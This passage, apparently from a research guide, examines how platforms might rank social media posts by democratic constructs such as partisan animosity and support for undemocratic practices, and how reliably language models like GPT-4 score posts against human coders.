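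Some interventions improved one measure and worsened another. One told participants that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" tired of political conflict. It cut animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest reduction in the study, but slightly increased support for undemocratic practices. A platform that chose interventions only by their effect on animosity would have ranked it second. Another intervention showed scenes from countries where democracy had broken down, followed by the 2021 attack on the US Capitol. It reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points, mainly among the most conservative Republicans.

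The correlation with violence may be weak partly because average support for violence was already 10.8 out of 100, which left most participants little room to move down. This explanation works less well for undemocratic practices, since the best intervention lowered support for those by 5.8 points. That intervention showed people survey data on how few of their opponents favour breaking democratic rules.

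The results for undemocratic candidates give defenders of the link a better reply. Across the 25 interventions, effects on animosity correlated at 0.56 with effects on willingness to vote for such candidates. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that animosity has little effect on whether people approve of rule-breaking but does affect how they vote, because abandoning their own candidate would help a party they dislike. They add that only the four interventions that reduced animosity most, by about 9 points or more, significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates by this route. Earlier experiments with smaller effects on animosity may therefore have missed a real connection.

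That reply sets a high standard for a social media feed. Jia and colleagues found a reduction in animosity of 0.25 standard deviations, which would be about 5 points on the megastudy's scale. This is close to the average for the 25 interventions and roughly half the reduction from the top four. The comparison is approximate, because the megastudy combined the feeling thermometer with a task in which people divided 50 cents with a stranger from the other party. Still, it gives no reason to expect that a feed with an effect this size would change how people vote.

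One short exercise may also be a poor test of a process that takes years. Animosity between American partisans has grown over decades, and democratic norms might weaken slowly as a result. Two weeks after the megastudy, its effects on animosity had shrunk to about a third of their original size, and its effects on support for undemocratic practices had almost vanished. Voelkel and colleagues argue that lasting change probably requires repeated exposure, and they name feed algorithms as one way to provide it. Stray and colleagues changed people's feeds for up to six months and found no effect on support for partisan violence. But their rankings lowered polarisation by only about 0.03 standard deviations, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a large and lasting reduction would do.

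Protecting democratic norms is not the only reason to reduce animosity. In the megastudy, interventions that lowered animosity also tended to lower social distrust (correlation 0.73), reluctance to mix with the other party (0.71) and opposition to cooperation between the parties (0.60). Many people would want those changes for their own sake. A platform that chooses animosity as its construct can reasonably claim to be working on goodwill and cooperation, but present evidence doesn't support a claim that it is protecting elections.

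### Broader inventories of values

A platform could avoid relying on one political construct by starting from a wider set of values, such as Schwartz's 19 basic values, which Epstein and colleagues used to compare X users with their feeds. Schwartz's theory arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values tend to be compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict. Achievement, for example, concerns a person's own success and lies across the circle from caring, which concerns the welfare of others. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues chose this theory for their feeds because any ranking has to favour some values at the expense of others, and the circle shows in advance which ones are likely to conflict. Researchers have also tested the theory in many populations, whereas the megastudy covered only American partisans.

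None of the 19 values in Schwartz's theory is democracy, however. Someone who prizes tradition may accept or reject an election loss, and so may someone who prizes independent thought. The theory is therefore better for matching a feed to a person's priorities than for protecting rules that everyone has to share.

Other inventories contain more explicitly civic values. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, by Jonathan Stray and co-authors, lists over 30 values, including well-being, freedom of expression and civic engagement, compiled by experts from several disciplines. The list is useful for noticing what a platform has left out, but less useful for ranking, because "civic engagement" does not come with a tested questionnaire or codebook. Jia and colleagues observe that connecting these values to working systems remains difficult.

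Alexandria, a library for ranking feeds, is closer to a usable tool. It combines values from six existing systems, including those of the psychologists Milton Rokeach and Abraham Maslow. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who are comparing it with their own approach, criticise it for not recording which values conflict. The gap would still cause trouble in practice, because an engineer who promoted both freedom of expression and well-being would not notice the tension until a cruel but lawful joke came up.

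Ranking by more values also makes a feed harder to understand. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked users to distinguish a feed ranked by their chosen values from one ranked by X. Users could do so, but less reliably when the ranking combined several values, though the decline eventually levelled off. A platform that optimised for 30 values might produce a feed in which users could not recognise any of them.

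| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness as a democratic target |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity metrics of Vrijenhoek and colleagues | Explicit link to theories of democracy | Validity still needs testing |
| Eight variables from the megastudy | Tested on 32,059 partisans | Mixes attitudes that respond differently |
| Schwartz's 19 values | Built around conflicts between values | No value for democratic rules |
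| List of over 30 values | Wide coverage, including civic values | No ready-made measures |
| Alexandria | Draws on six value systems | Does not record conflicts |

### Criteria for choosing a construct

A sensible starting point is a construct that researchers have already measured reliably in people and, ideally, seen change in an experiment. The megastudy's variables meet this standard for American partisans, but the five diversity metrics do not yet, and Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call for more work on the metrics' validity. Even a well-tested survey question needs a separate check when a language model applies it to posts.

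The construct should also be acceptable to supporters of rival parties before they know which posts it will demote. Swapping the party names is a simple test, and most of the megastudy's political questions still make sense after the swap. A rule about rejecting election results is partisan if it sounds fair only when it applies to the other side. A rule that passes this test can still affect the parties unequally. Republicans in the megastudy scored higher on support for undemocratic practices and candidates, while Democrats scored higher on support for violence and on social distance, although the two parties' answers overlapped a great deal. The choice among these variables could therefore affect which party's supporters have more of their posts demoted, so it is partly a question of who is entitled to choose.

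Some constructs are difficult or impossible to measure from a single post. A post may contain insults against the other party or calls to reject an election, but it will rarely show whether its author would welcome a close friend from the other side. Fragmentation cannot be measured from a single post at all because it describes how much different users' feeds overlap, so engineers cannot add it to the weighted sum that ranks posts. Representation likewise depends on the whole mix of posts a user sees. Platforms can adjust for such things after scoring, as X does when it ranks additional posts from the same author lower, but a post-by-post method alone would leave out several of the qualities that democratic theorists care about most.

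Finally, there should be evidence that changing the construct changes the outcome the platform says it wants. Partisan animosity is easy to recognise in posts and predicts trust and cooperation well, but its link to support for democratic rules is weak. Support for undemocratic practices is much closer to that outcome, but open calls to ignore an election result are probably rare in most people's feeds, so a ranking based on them alone might change little of what users see.

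## Turning the construct into a score for each post

The megastudy's survey questions measure people's attitudes, but a ranking algorithm has to score posts. To produce those scores, Jia and colleagues collected a sample of political posts, wrote a codebook for the eight variables, rated the posts by hand and then turned the codebook into instructions for GPT-4. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to score posts on X while people waited for their feeds to load. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used a similar approach for Schwartz's 19 values.

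### What a high score means

In one of the megastudy's questions, partisans rate from 0 to 100 how much they agree that their party's governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by judges the other party appointed. Because this scale measures a person's attitude and a post has none, Jia and colleagues chose to score each post by how much it would promote the attitude in its audience.

That is a prediction about readers, and it may not match what the author believes or what the text says. Suppose someone quotes a threat against the other party's voters to condemn it. The author opposes violence, but the text contains a violent threat, and readers may become more hostile to the party the threat came from. An insult can also raise animosity toward a group its author did not intend. A Republican who reads a Democrat's attack on Republicans may come to like Democrats less.

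To rate the posts, the coders looked for features of the text, such as name-calling, that they expected to influence readers, but they did not observe these effects. Piccardi and colleagues changed the question again by asking whether a post *expresses* each attitude. A model can judge this more easily from the text alone, but the answer is no longer a prediction about readers.

### Collecting posts to rate

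Jia and colleagues took their posts from CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for monitoring public Facebook posts. They searched nine categories of page, including those of politicians, parties and government bodies, and gathered the 10,000 posts with the most interactions between 1 January and 1 February 2023. They grouped these posts by engagement and sampled across the groups to get 405 posts, with between 24 and 92,520 interactions each. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024, so anyone repeating the method would need another source.

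The sample contains posts from political pages in a single month, which may differ from what ordinary users write about politics. It also contains very few examples of the most serious content, because the researchers sampled by engagement rather than by attitude. Human coders gave the lowest rating for support for undemocratic practices to about 99% of the 200 posts later used for testing, and did the same for support for undemocratic candidates. That leaves about two posts for each attitude to test whether a model can recognise it. A researcher repeating the work could search separately for posts that reject election results and add them to the sample.

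### Rating a post with the codebook

Two members of the team adapted the megastudy's definitions into a codebook. For each variable, a rating of 1 means the post shows no sign of it, 2 means some sign, and 3 means a strong sign. The coders rated posts by checking for listed features, some of which they added as they read the posts. One addition, "emotion or exaggeration", ended up in the lists for all eight variables.

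The features for partisan animosity are partisan name-calling and emotion or exaggeration. A post with neither gets a 1, a post with one gets a 2 and a post with both gets a 3. The same rule applies to opposition to cooperation, social distrust and biased evaluation of facts, which each have their own two features. The other four variables have three features each, and a post needs all three to get a 3. The eight ratings add up to a total between 8 and 24.

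Suppose a user posts this: "Those Blue Party crooks shut our hospital and they will NEVER stop lying about it. Any senator who makes a deal with them is a fool." The table shows how the codebook applies to this post.

| Variable | Features to look for | Features in this post | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | Partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | Both | 3 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | Support for such practices; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | Name-calling and emotion | 2 |
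| Support for partisan violence | Support for such violence; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | Name-calling and emotion | 2 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | Support for such candidates; partisan name-calling; emotion or exaggeration | Name-calling and emotion | 1 |
| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | Both | 3 |
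| Social distrust | Name-calling or terms that reduce trust; emotion or exaggeration | Both | 3 |
| Social distance | Terms that increase distrust, hate or prejudice; emotion or exaggeration; an event that damages communities | All three | 3 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | Partial facts or a political stance on a controversial issue; emotion or exaggeration | Both | 3 |
| **Total** | | | **20** |

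The rating for undemocratic candidates is a judgment call because the printed rule does not cover a post that has name-calling and emotion but does not support such a candidate. A rater who followed the pattern of the two rows above it would give a 2, for a total of 21.

The post gets 20 points out of 24 without supporting violence or any breach of democratic rules. Much of that total comes from counting the same few words several times. "Crooks", for example, is relevant to six of the ratings that are above 1. If the user had written "The Blue Party's health budget is too small, and senators should vote against it", the post would get a 2 for taking a stance on a controversial issue and a 1 for everything else, a total of 9. Both posts oppose the same party's health policy, so the 11-point difference comes mainly from hostility and tone.

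### Turning the codebook into a prompt

Jia and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for each variable, so rating one post takes eight requests to the model. Each prompt has four parts:

1. an instruction to rate the message from 1 to 3 for the named variable
2. a short definition of the variable, with examples where the term needs them
3. the list of features and the rule for turning them into a rating
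4. a fixed format for the answer, with the rating first and then a reason

The post follows in a separate message. The fixed format lets a program extract the number. The reason can help a researcher find a badly worded rule, but it may not show how the model arrived at the rating, because the model writes it after choosing the rating.

The prompts are zero-shot, meaning they contain no rated examples. The researchers still needed the 405 hand-rated posts to find out whether the prompts worked. They used 205 to refine the wording and reserved the other 200 for a final test. Wording adjusted to suit particular posts tends to do better on those posts than on new ones, so only the 200 reserved posts give a fair result. Anyone who changed the prompts after seeing that result would need new posts for another test.

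Anyone repeating the work also needs the model's settings. Jia and colleagues used GPT-4 (version gpt-4-0314) at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words, and at this setting the same post can get different ratings on different runs. A careful replication would rate some posts several times to see how much the totals vary. It would probably also use a newer model, which might respond differently to the same instructions and would need its own test against the human ratings.

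### Counting factors on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran a ten-day experiment on X in the summer of 2024, using a browser extension to reorder participants' "For You" feeds. They looked for posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, which they called AAPA. Their system first picked out political posts, using a broad definition that included social issues, news and current events. It then asked GPT-3.5 Turbo eight yes-or-no questions about each one, one for each variable in the megastudy. A post with at least four yeses counted as AAPA. Before the extension reordered the feeds, about a third of the political posts participants saw met this threshold, and these made up roughly a tenth of all the posts in their feeds.

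The new prompts kept the definitions but dropped the separate checks for name-calling and emotion. The angry tone of the tenants' post about the march raised its animosity rating under the earlier codebook. Without those checks, the post should get a no for animosity because it attacks no party.

The hospital post still qualifies as AAPA, with the minimum of four yeses. It expresses dislike of the Blue Party and opposition to working with it. It also fits the prompt for social distance, which mentions terms that increase distrust, and the prompt for biased evaluation of facts, which mentions taking a political stance on a controversial issue. The other four answers should be no. For example, social distrust means distrust of people in general, but the post attacks only politicians.

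A single different answer would have let it through, which is the main disadvantage of a threshold compared with a sum. If a model gets one rating wrong, the 8-to-24 total moves by only a point or two. With a threshold, the same mistake doesn't matter for a post with one factor or seven, but it decides the outcome for a post with three or four. A threshold also gives a post with four factors the same label as a post with eight, although Piccardi and colleagues used the full count when deciding how far down to move a post. But a threshold leaves alone posts with only one or two factors, which protects a good deal of ordinary partisan argument that a ranking based on the sum would affect.

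Neither method distinguishes between serious and minor factors. Piccardi and colleagues found that some factors tended to occur together in the posts that X recommended. Partisan animosity, social distrust, social distance and biased evaluation of facts formed one group. Support for undemocratic practices, undemocratic candidates and partisan violence formed another, and opposition to cooperation belonged to neither. A post with all four factors in the first group reaches the threshold even if it accepts every democratic rule, while a post with only the three in the second group does not, although these are the three that Voelkel and colleagues class as antidemocratic.

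Most calls for violence against the other party will also express dislike of it, which would bring the count to four. But a politely worded case for ignoring an election result might not reach four. A platform mainly concerned with democratic rules could demote any post with even one of those three factors. Each decision would then depend on a single answer from the model, about content so rare that researchers would struggle to test how accurate those answers are.

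### Rating 19 values in one prompt

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues rate the values a post supports, rather than the harm it might do. Their prompt to GPT-4o contains definitions of Schwartz's 19 values, two posts the researchers had rated, and the post to be rated. The model returns a number from 0 to 6 for each value. The table compares the three designs.

| | Jia and colleagues | Piccardi and colleagues | Jahanbakhsh and colleagues |
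|---|---|---|---|
| What the model rates | Eight harmful attitudes | Eight harmful attitudes | 19 values |
| Answer for each | 1 to 3 | Yes or no | 0 to 6 |
| Prompts | One per attitude | One per attitude, for up to ten posts at a time | One for all 19 values |
| Rated examples in the prompt | None | None | Two |
| Result for each post | Total from 8 to 24 | Count from 0 to 8, with a threshold at 4 | 19 separate ratings |

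Schwartz's theory treats values as related to one another, so the researchers put all 19 in the same prompt instead of building a separate classifier for each. This also replaces 19 requests with one. But changing the definition of one value could alter the ratings for the others, so the researchers would have to check all of them again. With separate prompts, an engineer can correct the rule for partisan violence without affecting the rest. Piccardi and colleagues accepted a related risk when they put up to ten posts in each prompt, since a mild insult could be rated as milder beside nine vicious ones.

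Yes-or-no answers do not distinguish a sarcastic aside from a tirade. The 1-to-3 scale does so only roughly, because one insult and one exaggeration together are enough for a 3 on partisan animosity. The 0-to-6 scale measures strength directly, which should let a ranking separate posts that barely touch on a value from posts devoted to it. But the prompt describes only three points on the scale (0 for not at all, 1 for a little and 6 for strongly), which leaves the difference between a 3 and a 4 up to the model.

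A score of 0 is also ambiguous, because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give it both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A holiday photo and a rant against immigrants could therefore both get a 0 for tolerance. Ranking by that score would help tolerant posts rise but would not push the rant below the photo. The hospital post might get a few points for caring or the security of society, but its ratings would not record the insults.

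The harm scores have the opposite gap because they identify posts to demote but do not distinguish, among the rest, posts that build trust between the parties from posts that are only harmless. They also apply to much less of the feed. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found at least one value in 94.4% of 212,663 posts from users' feeds, whereas the AAPA threshold picked out about a tenth of what participants saw. Value ratings can therefore reorder almost an entire feed, but someone must still decide which values to promote. A harm score already includes that decision, so it is simpler to use, but people who reject the construct can also object to it more easily.

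The two systems also use different parts of a post. The one for Schwartz's values uses text, images, link previews and quoted posts. Piccardi and colleagues used only the text of the post, any quoted text, and the title and description of a linked article, so their system would have missed a hostile meme with a harmless caption.

### Speed, cost and smaller models

Eight requests per post are practical for a sample of 405, which takes 3,240 requests, but harder to manage for a live feed. Each time a participant in the X experiment loaded more posts, the extension received about 30. Asking the model one question at a time about each post would have taken 240 requests. About a third of the posts were political, so filtering out the others cuts this to roughly 80, and putting ten posts in each prompt cuts it to 8. The system also stored every post's score, so a post that appeared in many participants'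 feeds needed scoring only once.

Even so, the process added about three seconds when a participant first opened the feed. Piccardi and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over a stronger model for its speed and ran the requests in parallel. The control group had the same delay, so the delay cannot explain any difference between the groups, and only 2.8% of participants mentioned the slowdown. If the model took longer than eight seconds, the system recorded the factor as absent. That kept the feed usable, but slow responses could only lower a post's count, and one late answer would have been enough to let the hospital post through.

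Researchers who want to run a similar experiment can start from *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide with open-source code. It explains how to intercept and reorder a feed with as little delay as possible.

Scoring posts would be easier for a platform than for outside researchers, who see a post only when it arrives in someone's feed. A platform could score each post at publication and store the result before anyone reads it. The computation needed would also grow more slowly than for predicting engagement, because these civic scores are the same for every reader. If a million people see a post, the platform has to predict engagement a million times but score the post for animosity only once.

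Distillation, in which engineers train a much smaller model to reproduce a large model's labels, can reduce the cost further. Piccardi and colleagues built their political filter this way. GPT-4 labelled 50,000 posts as political or not, and the team used 45,000 of them to train RoBERTa, a small language model they could run on their own server. The filter took about half a second per feed. In a comparison with human judgments of 300 posts, the filter found about 90% of the political posts, and about 92% of the posts it selected were political. The system did not score the political posts that the filter missed, even if they were hostile.

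The team distilled only this first step and left the eight harder questions to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Jia and colleagues suggest distilling the ratings too, or using a large model to test a construct and then training a custom model for it. Either would be harder than distilling a political filter. GPT-4 labelled about a third of the 50,000 posts as political, which gave RoBERTa thousands of examples, but a random sample of the same size might contain very few calls to reject an election. The small model would also reproduce the large model's mistakes.

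More recent research systems still rely on large models. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues prompted GPT-4o directly and mention smaller or rival models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Llama, as possible substitutes. According to *The Ranking Effect* (2025), the Alexandria library uses language-model classifiers to re-rank feeds in real time by 78 values, including wisdom and usefulness. Epstein and colleagues trained GPT-4o further, but they still had to run a large model.

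One reason to keep the large model is that it is easier to change. A researcher who finds a fault in the codebook can rewrite a prompt in minutes, but would have to relabel posts and retrain a distilled model. Small models can also go out of date as politics changes. The X experiment used a filter trained on posts from July 2023 a year later, in the middle of a presidential campaign. The accuracy figures come from the 2023 posts, so they may overstate how well the filter recognised political posts about candidates and events that had since entered the news.

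## Checking whether the score measures the construct

A language model will return a rating for any post, even if the rating is meaningless. Before a platform ranks posts by such ratings, someone has to check that they are consistent and that they capture the construct they are named after. Social scientists call these properties reliability and construct validity. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) argues that computer scientists should test for both instead of judging a model mainly by how well it predicts new data.

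Software that chose American patients for extra medical care predicted each patient's future costs, on the assumption that the sickest people cost the most. Black patients had less access to care than white patients with the same needs, so their past costs were lower and the software often passed them over. It could have predicted costs perfectly and still chosen the wrong patients. Similarly, a model could match human coders perfectly and still demote the wrong posts if the coders' ratings don't measure the intended value.

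### Reliability and the kinds of validity

Jacobs and Wallach concentrate on test–retest reliability, the extent to which repeated measurements agree when the thing measured has not changed. They describe an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. A post's text doesn't change between two ratings, so any difference in the scores is error. Jia and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a setting that lets its answers vary, but in their published checks they compare its answers with people's, not with its own from a second run.

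Jacobs and Wallach set aside agreement between human raters, which they consider less relevant to quantitative methods. Agreement matters here because the human ratings are the standard for judging the model.

No single test establishes validity, and it is always a matter of degree. The table applies five kinds of validity from their framework to the anti-democratic score. The framework also includes face validity (whether the results look plausible) and hypothesis validity (whether they support substantive hypotheses about the construct).

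| Kind of validity | General question | Question for the anti-democratic score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | Do the codebook's features capture support for breaking democratic rules? |
| Convergent | Does it agree with trusted measures of the same construct? | Do GPT-4's ratings match good human ratings? |
| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up other constructs? | Does it separate contempt for democratic rules from anger? |
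| Predictive | Does it predict related things that its designers did not build into it? | Do people who see high-scoring posts become more hostile? |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Whose posts would a platform demote, and with what effect? |

### How closely GPT-4 matched the coders

Jia and colleagues mainly tested convergent validity. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement between raters with the amount expected by chance:

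alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. By a common convention, .80 is good and about .67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions.

The two coders' totals agreed at .895. On the 200 posts reserved for testing, GPT-4's totals agreed with the human totals at .78, with a Spearman rank correlation of .75. The average difference was 1.2 points on the 8-to-24 scale. The table gives the results for each variable, along with those for the older GPT-3.5 with the same prompts.

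| Variable | Alpha between the two coders | Alpha, GPT-4 and coders | Posts GPT-4 rated the same as the coders | Alpha, GPT-3.5 and coders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | .889 | .806 | 90.5% | .694 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | .798 | −.093 | 72.5% | −.003 |
| Support for partisan violence | .697 | .730 | 90.0% | .356 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | .798 | .321 | 97.5% | .039 |
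| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | .810 | .689 | 89.0% | .621 |
| Social distrust | .775 | .608 | 79.0% | .628 |
| Social distance | .807 | .685 | 77.5% | .637 |
| Biased evaluation of politicised facts | .756 | .507 | 56.0% | .737 |
| **Total score** | **.895** | **.778** | – | **.761** |

GPT-4 agreed with the coders less than they agreed with each other on the total and on every variable except partisan violence, seven of the eight. These figures don't support Piccardi and colleagues' later statement that the classifier labels posts as accurately as trained annotators agree with each other.

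Agreement with these coders is also limited evidence of validity. Jacobs and Wallach warn that matching a measure that has not been validated can give a false sense of security. The two coders wrote the codebook, and GPT-4 received instructions based on it, so their agreement with GPT-4 shows how well the model applies the codebook but cannot reveal a fault in it. A panel of Democrats and Republicans who had not written the codebook would provide a stronger test.

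### How a good total can hide a failure

Of the eight variables, support for undemocratic practices is closest to what most people would mean by "anti-democratic". GPT-4 gave 72.5% of the 200 test posts the same rating as the coders. The coders had given about 99% of those posts the lowest rating, 1, so a program that always answered "1" would have been about 99% accurate.

Only about two posts had a human rating above 1, so at least 53 of the 55 disagreements must be posts that GPT-4 rated too high. Even if GPT-4 flagged both of those posts, the coders would have agreed with at most about 4% of its ratings above 1. A platform that demoted every post GPT-4 flagged for this variable would have demoted about 25 harmless posts for each real case.

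GPT-4's accuracy for undemocratic candidates was much higher, at 97.5%, but it still made five errors, while always answering "1" would have produced about two. Across all eight variables, always answering "1" would have been 79.2% accurate on average, because the coders gave that answer so often. GPT-4 was 81.5% accurate. Accuracy is a poor measure when one answer is so common. GPT-4 could still recognise hostility, as its alpha of .806 for partisan animosity shows.

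The coders' own agreement on the two rarest variables is also fragile, because with so few cases a respectable alpha can depend on a single post. Suppose one coder gives a rating above 1 to two posts out of 200, and the other gives the same rating to those two and a third. Alpha would then be .798, the figure published for both variables. If the second coder also gave that rating to a fourth post, alpha would fall to about .66.

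The total can still look good because a variable that almost never changes has little effect on the order of posts. Most of the variation comes from the more common variables, which share features such as emotion and name-calling. Errors can also cancel out. GPT-4's totals were slightly lower than the coders' overall, even though it rated at least 53 posts too high on undemocratic practices, so it must have rated other variables too low.

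GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have seemed interchangeable to someone who saw only their total scores. GPT-3.5's totals matched the coders' about as well as GPT-4's did, with a Spearman correlation of .76. But its alpha was low for the three variables that Voelkel and colleagues class as antidemocratic: close to zero for undemocratic practices and candidates, and .356 for partisan violence.

Jia and colleagues attribute the poor results for the two rare variables to a shortage of examples. They argue that the errors did not seem to affect the overall ranking much, because these variables contributed little to the total even when people did the rating. In their later experiment, feeds ranked by GPT-4's scores reduced animosity by about as much as feeds ranked by human scores, which supports their argument for that outcome.

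The reply defends the ranking well but doesn't justify its name, because if support for undemocratic practices hardly affects the total, the total mainly measures hostility. Posts that were rare in the January 2023 sample may also become common when they matter most. There could be many more calls to reject the result in the weeks after a disputed election, and the errors would then affect far more of the ranking.

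The reply also doesn't carry over to the X experiment, where one wrong yes could be enough to make a post count as AAPA. To support their classifier, Piccardi and colleagues cite the high correlation with human judgment in the earlier study. But that study tested a 1-to-3 scale on Facebook posts, while the X experiment used reworded yes-or-no questions on posts from an election campaign. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which examines language models used as judges, notes that validity depends on context. The new questions therefore needed their own comparison with human ratings.

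### A rule with no rating for a calm proposal

The codebook may explain many of the 55 disagreements. For three of the variables, the table shows the rating each combination of features receives under the rules in Jia and colleagues' appendix. "Support" means support for the practice, violence or candidate in question.

| Features in the post | Undemocratic practices or partisan violence | Undemocratic candidates |
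|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Name-calling, emotion or both, without support | 2 | Not defined |
| Support alone | Not defined | 2 |
| Support with either name-calling or emotion | Not defined | Not defined |
| Support with both | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a user writes: "Our party lost on Tuesday. The state should set the result aside and let the present government stay in office." This post proposes to end democratic government, but it contains no insults or exaggeration. The rule for undemocratic practices has no rating for such a post, so the model could give it a 1, 2 or 3 without breaking its instructions. An angry complaint about a hospital closure must get a 2.

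Even a 3 would make little difference. The post gets a 2 for biased evaluation of facts because it takes a political stance on a controversial issue, and a 1 on each of the remaining six variables, so its total would be between 9 and 11. The hospital post from the previous section, which insults the "Blue Party" but accepts every democratic rule, gets 20. A feed that placed high-scoring posts at the bottom would show the proposal to ignore the election well above the complaint about the hospital.

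The rating fails on content validity because the codebook ties support for undemocratic practices to the tone in which people express it. It also fails on discriminant validity because it rises with anger in posts that don't support any such practice.

The human coders don't seem to have followed the printed rule either. Under that rule, any post with name-calling or emotion gets at least a 2 for undemocratic practices. The rule for partisan animosity uses the same two features, so every post above 1 on animosity should also be above 1 on undemocratic practices. The coders gave about 99% of the posts a 1 for undemocratic practices, so if they had followed both rules, they would have given about 99% a 1 for animosity too. GPT-4's 19 disagreements with them about animosity would then have made alpha much lower than the published .806.

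The coders therefore probably gave a 1 unless a post supported an undemocratic practice, which is the sensible way to read the construct. GPT-4 had only the written rule, and may have given dozens of angry posts a 2 because the rule required it. If so, the problem is the prompt, not the model's understanding of politics. Rerunning the same 200 posts with a corrected rule would show how many disagreements disappear.

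For partisan violence, the coders apparently did apply the rule as printed. The published accuracy and alpha fit a sample in which about a quarter of the posts got a 2. It is hard to believe that a quarter of these posts, which came from the pages of politicians, parties and government bodies, showed some support for violence. The good agreement probably means that the coders and GPT-4 both recognised angry partisan posts. Face validity is worth checking because a glance at how many posts got each rating would have raised doubts about what the ratings measured.

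A simple correction would be to score a post 1 if it doesn't support the practice, 2 if its support is qualified or implied, and 3 if its support is clear, whatever the tone. The yes-or-no prompts for these variables on X already leave tone out.

### Whether eight ratings measure eight attitudes

The codebook gives opposition to bipartisan cooperation and social distrust identical feature lists and rating rules. A coder who followed the rules exactly would give every post the same rating for both, although someone can distrust strangers and still want the parties to work together. GPT-4 disagreed with the coders on 22 posts for opposition to cooperation and 42 for distrust. These numbers would be the same if GPT-4 and the coders had both followed the rules, so at least one of them was relying on the variables' names and definitions, and the codebook does not fully describe how the ratings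 were produced.

The yes-or-no labels from the X experiment are somewhat better evidence of separate attitudes, because the three antidemocratic factors tended to appear together and apart from animosity and distrust. But some of that grouping may come from the wording of the prompts. The social distance prompt mentions hate and prejudice, so it will pick up many posts that express partisan animosity. The prompts for practices and candidates share a list of examples, including attacks on the courts and on election results.

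### Whether the score predicts its effect on readers

Because Jia and colleagues meant the score as a prediction about readers, the natural test would be to show different posts to randomly chosen readers and measure their attitudes afterwards.

Piccardi and colleagues provide some evidence from X. In an exploratory analysis that adjusted for people's initial feelings towards the other party, those who saw a larger share of political posts expressing partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased evaluation of facts felt colder towards that party at the end of the study. For animosity, the model predicts a difference of about 8 degrees on the feeling thermometer (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 13.5) between someone who saw it in every political post and someone who saw it in none.

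This analysis supports the score as a measure of content that makes people feel colder towards opponents. It is weaker evidence than an experiment on individual posts, because people who were already growing more hostile may have sought out or received more hostile posts. It also covers only one outcome, while a score named after eight attitudes would ideally predict all eight. For example, it doesn't test whether posts supporting undemocratic practices make readers more willing to accept them.

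### What an average of human ratings can hide

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues had a better standard of comparison for their classifier of Schwartz's 19 values. They used 4,562 posts from X, each rated by at least four people, and compared GPT-4o's rating with the average human rating. On the scale from 0 to 6, the model was off by 0.95 points on average. A single person was off by 1.07 points from the average of the other raters. GPT-4o did at least as well as an individual on every value except stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

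The comparison slightly favours the model. For a post with four raters, GPT-4o is judged against the average of all four, while each person is judged against the average of the other three, which is a little noisier. The larger problem is that an average can be a rating that nobody gave. Suppose four people rate how strongly a post about removing books from school libraries supports caring for others. Two conservatives see the removal as protecting children and give the post a 6, and two liberals give it a 0, so the average is 3.

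| Rater | Rating | Standard of comparison | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each conservative | 6 | Average of the other three: 2 | 4 |
| Each liberal | 0 | Average of the other three: 4 | 4 |
| Model | 3 | Average of all four: 3 | 0 |

The model gets a perfect result although none of the four would accept its answer. A platform would then treat the post like one everybody agreed was moderately caring. If the model had answered 0, its error would have been 3 overall, but 0 against the liberals' answers and 6 against the conservatives'. A single average error does not show which group a model resembles.

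This may also help explain why Epstein and colleagues, who compared an off-the-shelf GPT-4o with individual people instead of an average, reached a less favourable conclusion. Ratings near the middle of the scale can keep the average error low even if they don't track which posts people rate higher. The two teams may also have prompted the model differently.

Raters sometimes disagree because one is tired or misreads a post, and averaging their ratings reduces this noise. When raters disagree along party lines, the disagreement reflects how each party understands the construct, and adding raters would only give a more precise estimate of a compromise between the two. Researchers can distinguish these cases by checking whether raters agree more with members of their own party than with members of the other. If they do, a platform has to decide whose reading to use, or leave disputed posts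 where they are in the ranking.

### Political bias, dialect, irony and quotation

Errors matter more when they fall mainly on one group. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite earlier research finding that language models tend to produce text that leans left or reflects Western values. A model that leans left when it writes might also be unfair when it applies a codebook, so this needs testing.

The X experiment shows how hard it is to detect such a bias from totals. Piccardi and colleagues found that 34% of the political posts in Republicans' feeds counted as AAPA, compared with 29% in Democrats' feeds. Republicans' feeds may have contained more hostile posts that summer, or the model may have been more likely to label comparable posts in them as hostile. The percentages fit either explanation. A researcher could start by swapping the party names in a set of posts and checking whether the model's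 ratings change. That would not catch every bias, since each side has its own insults and slogans, so the researcher would also need to compare the model's ratings of real posts with ratings by people from both parties.

Dialect raises a similar problem. Jia and colleagues warn that a model that misreads a community's dialect may miss its anti-democratic posts. The model could also treat a friendly insult as a serious one. Their published error rates cover the whole sample, so a high error rate for a small community would barely change the overall rates.

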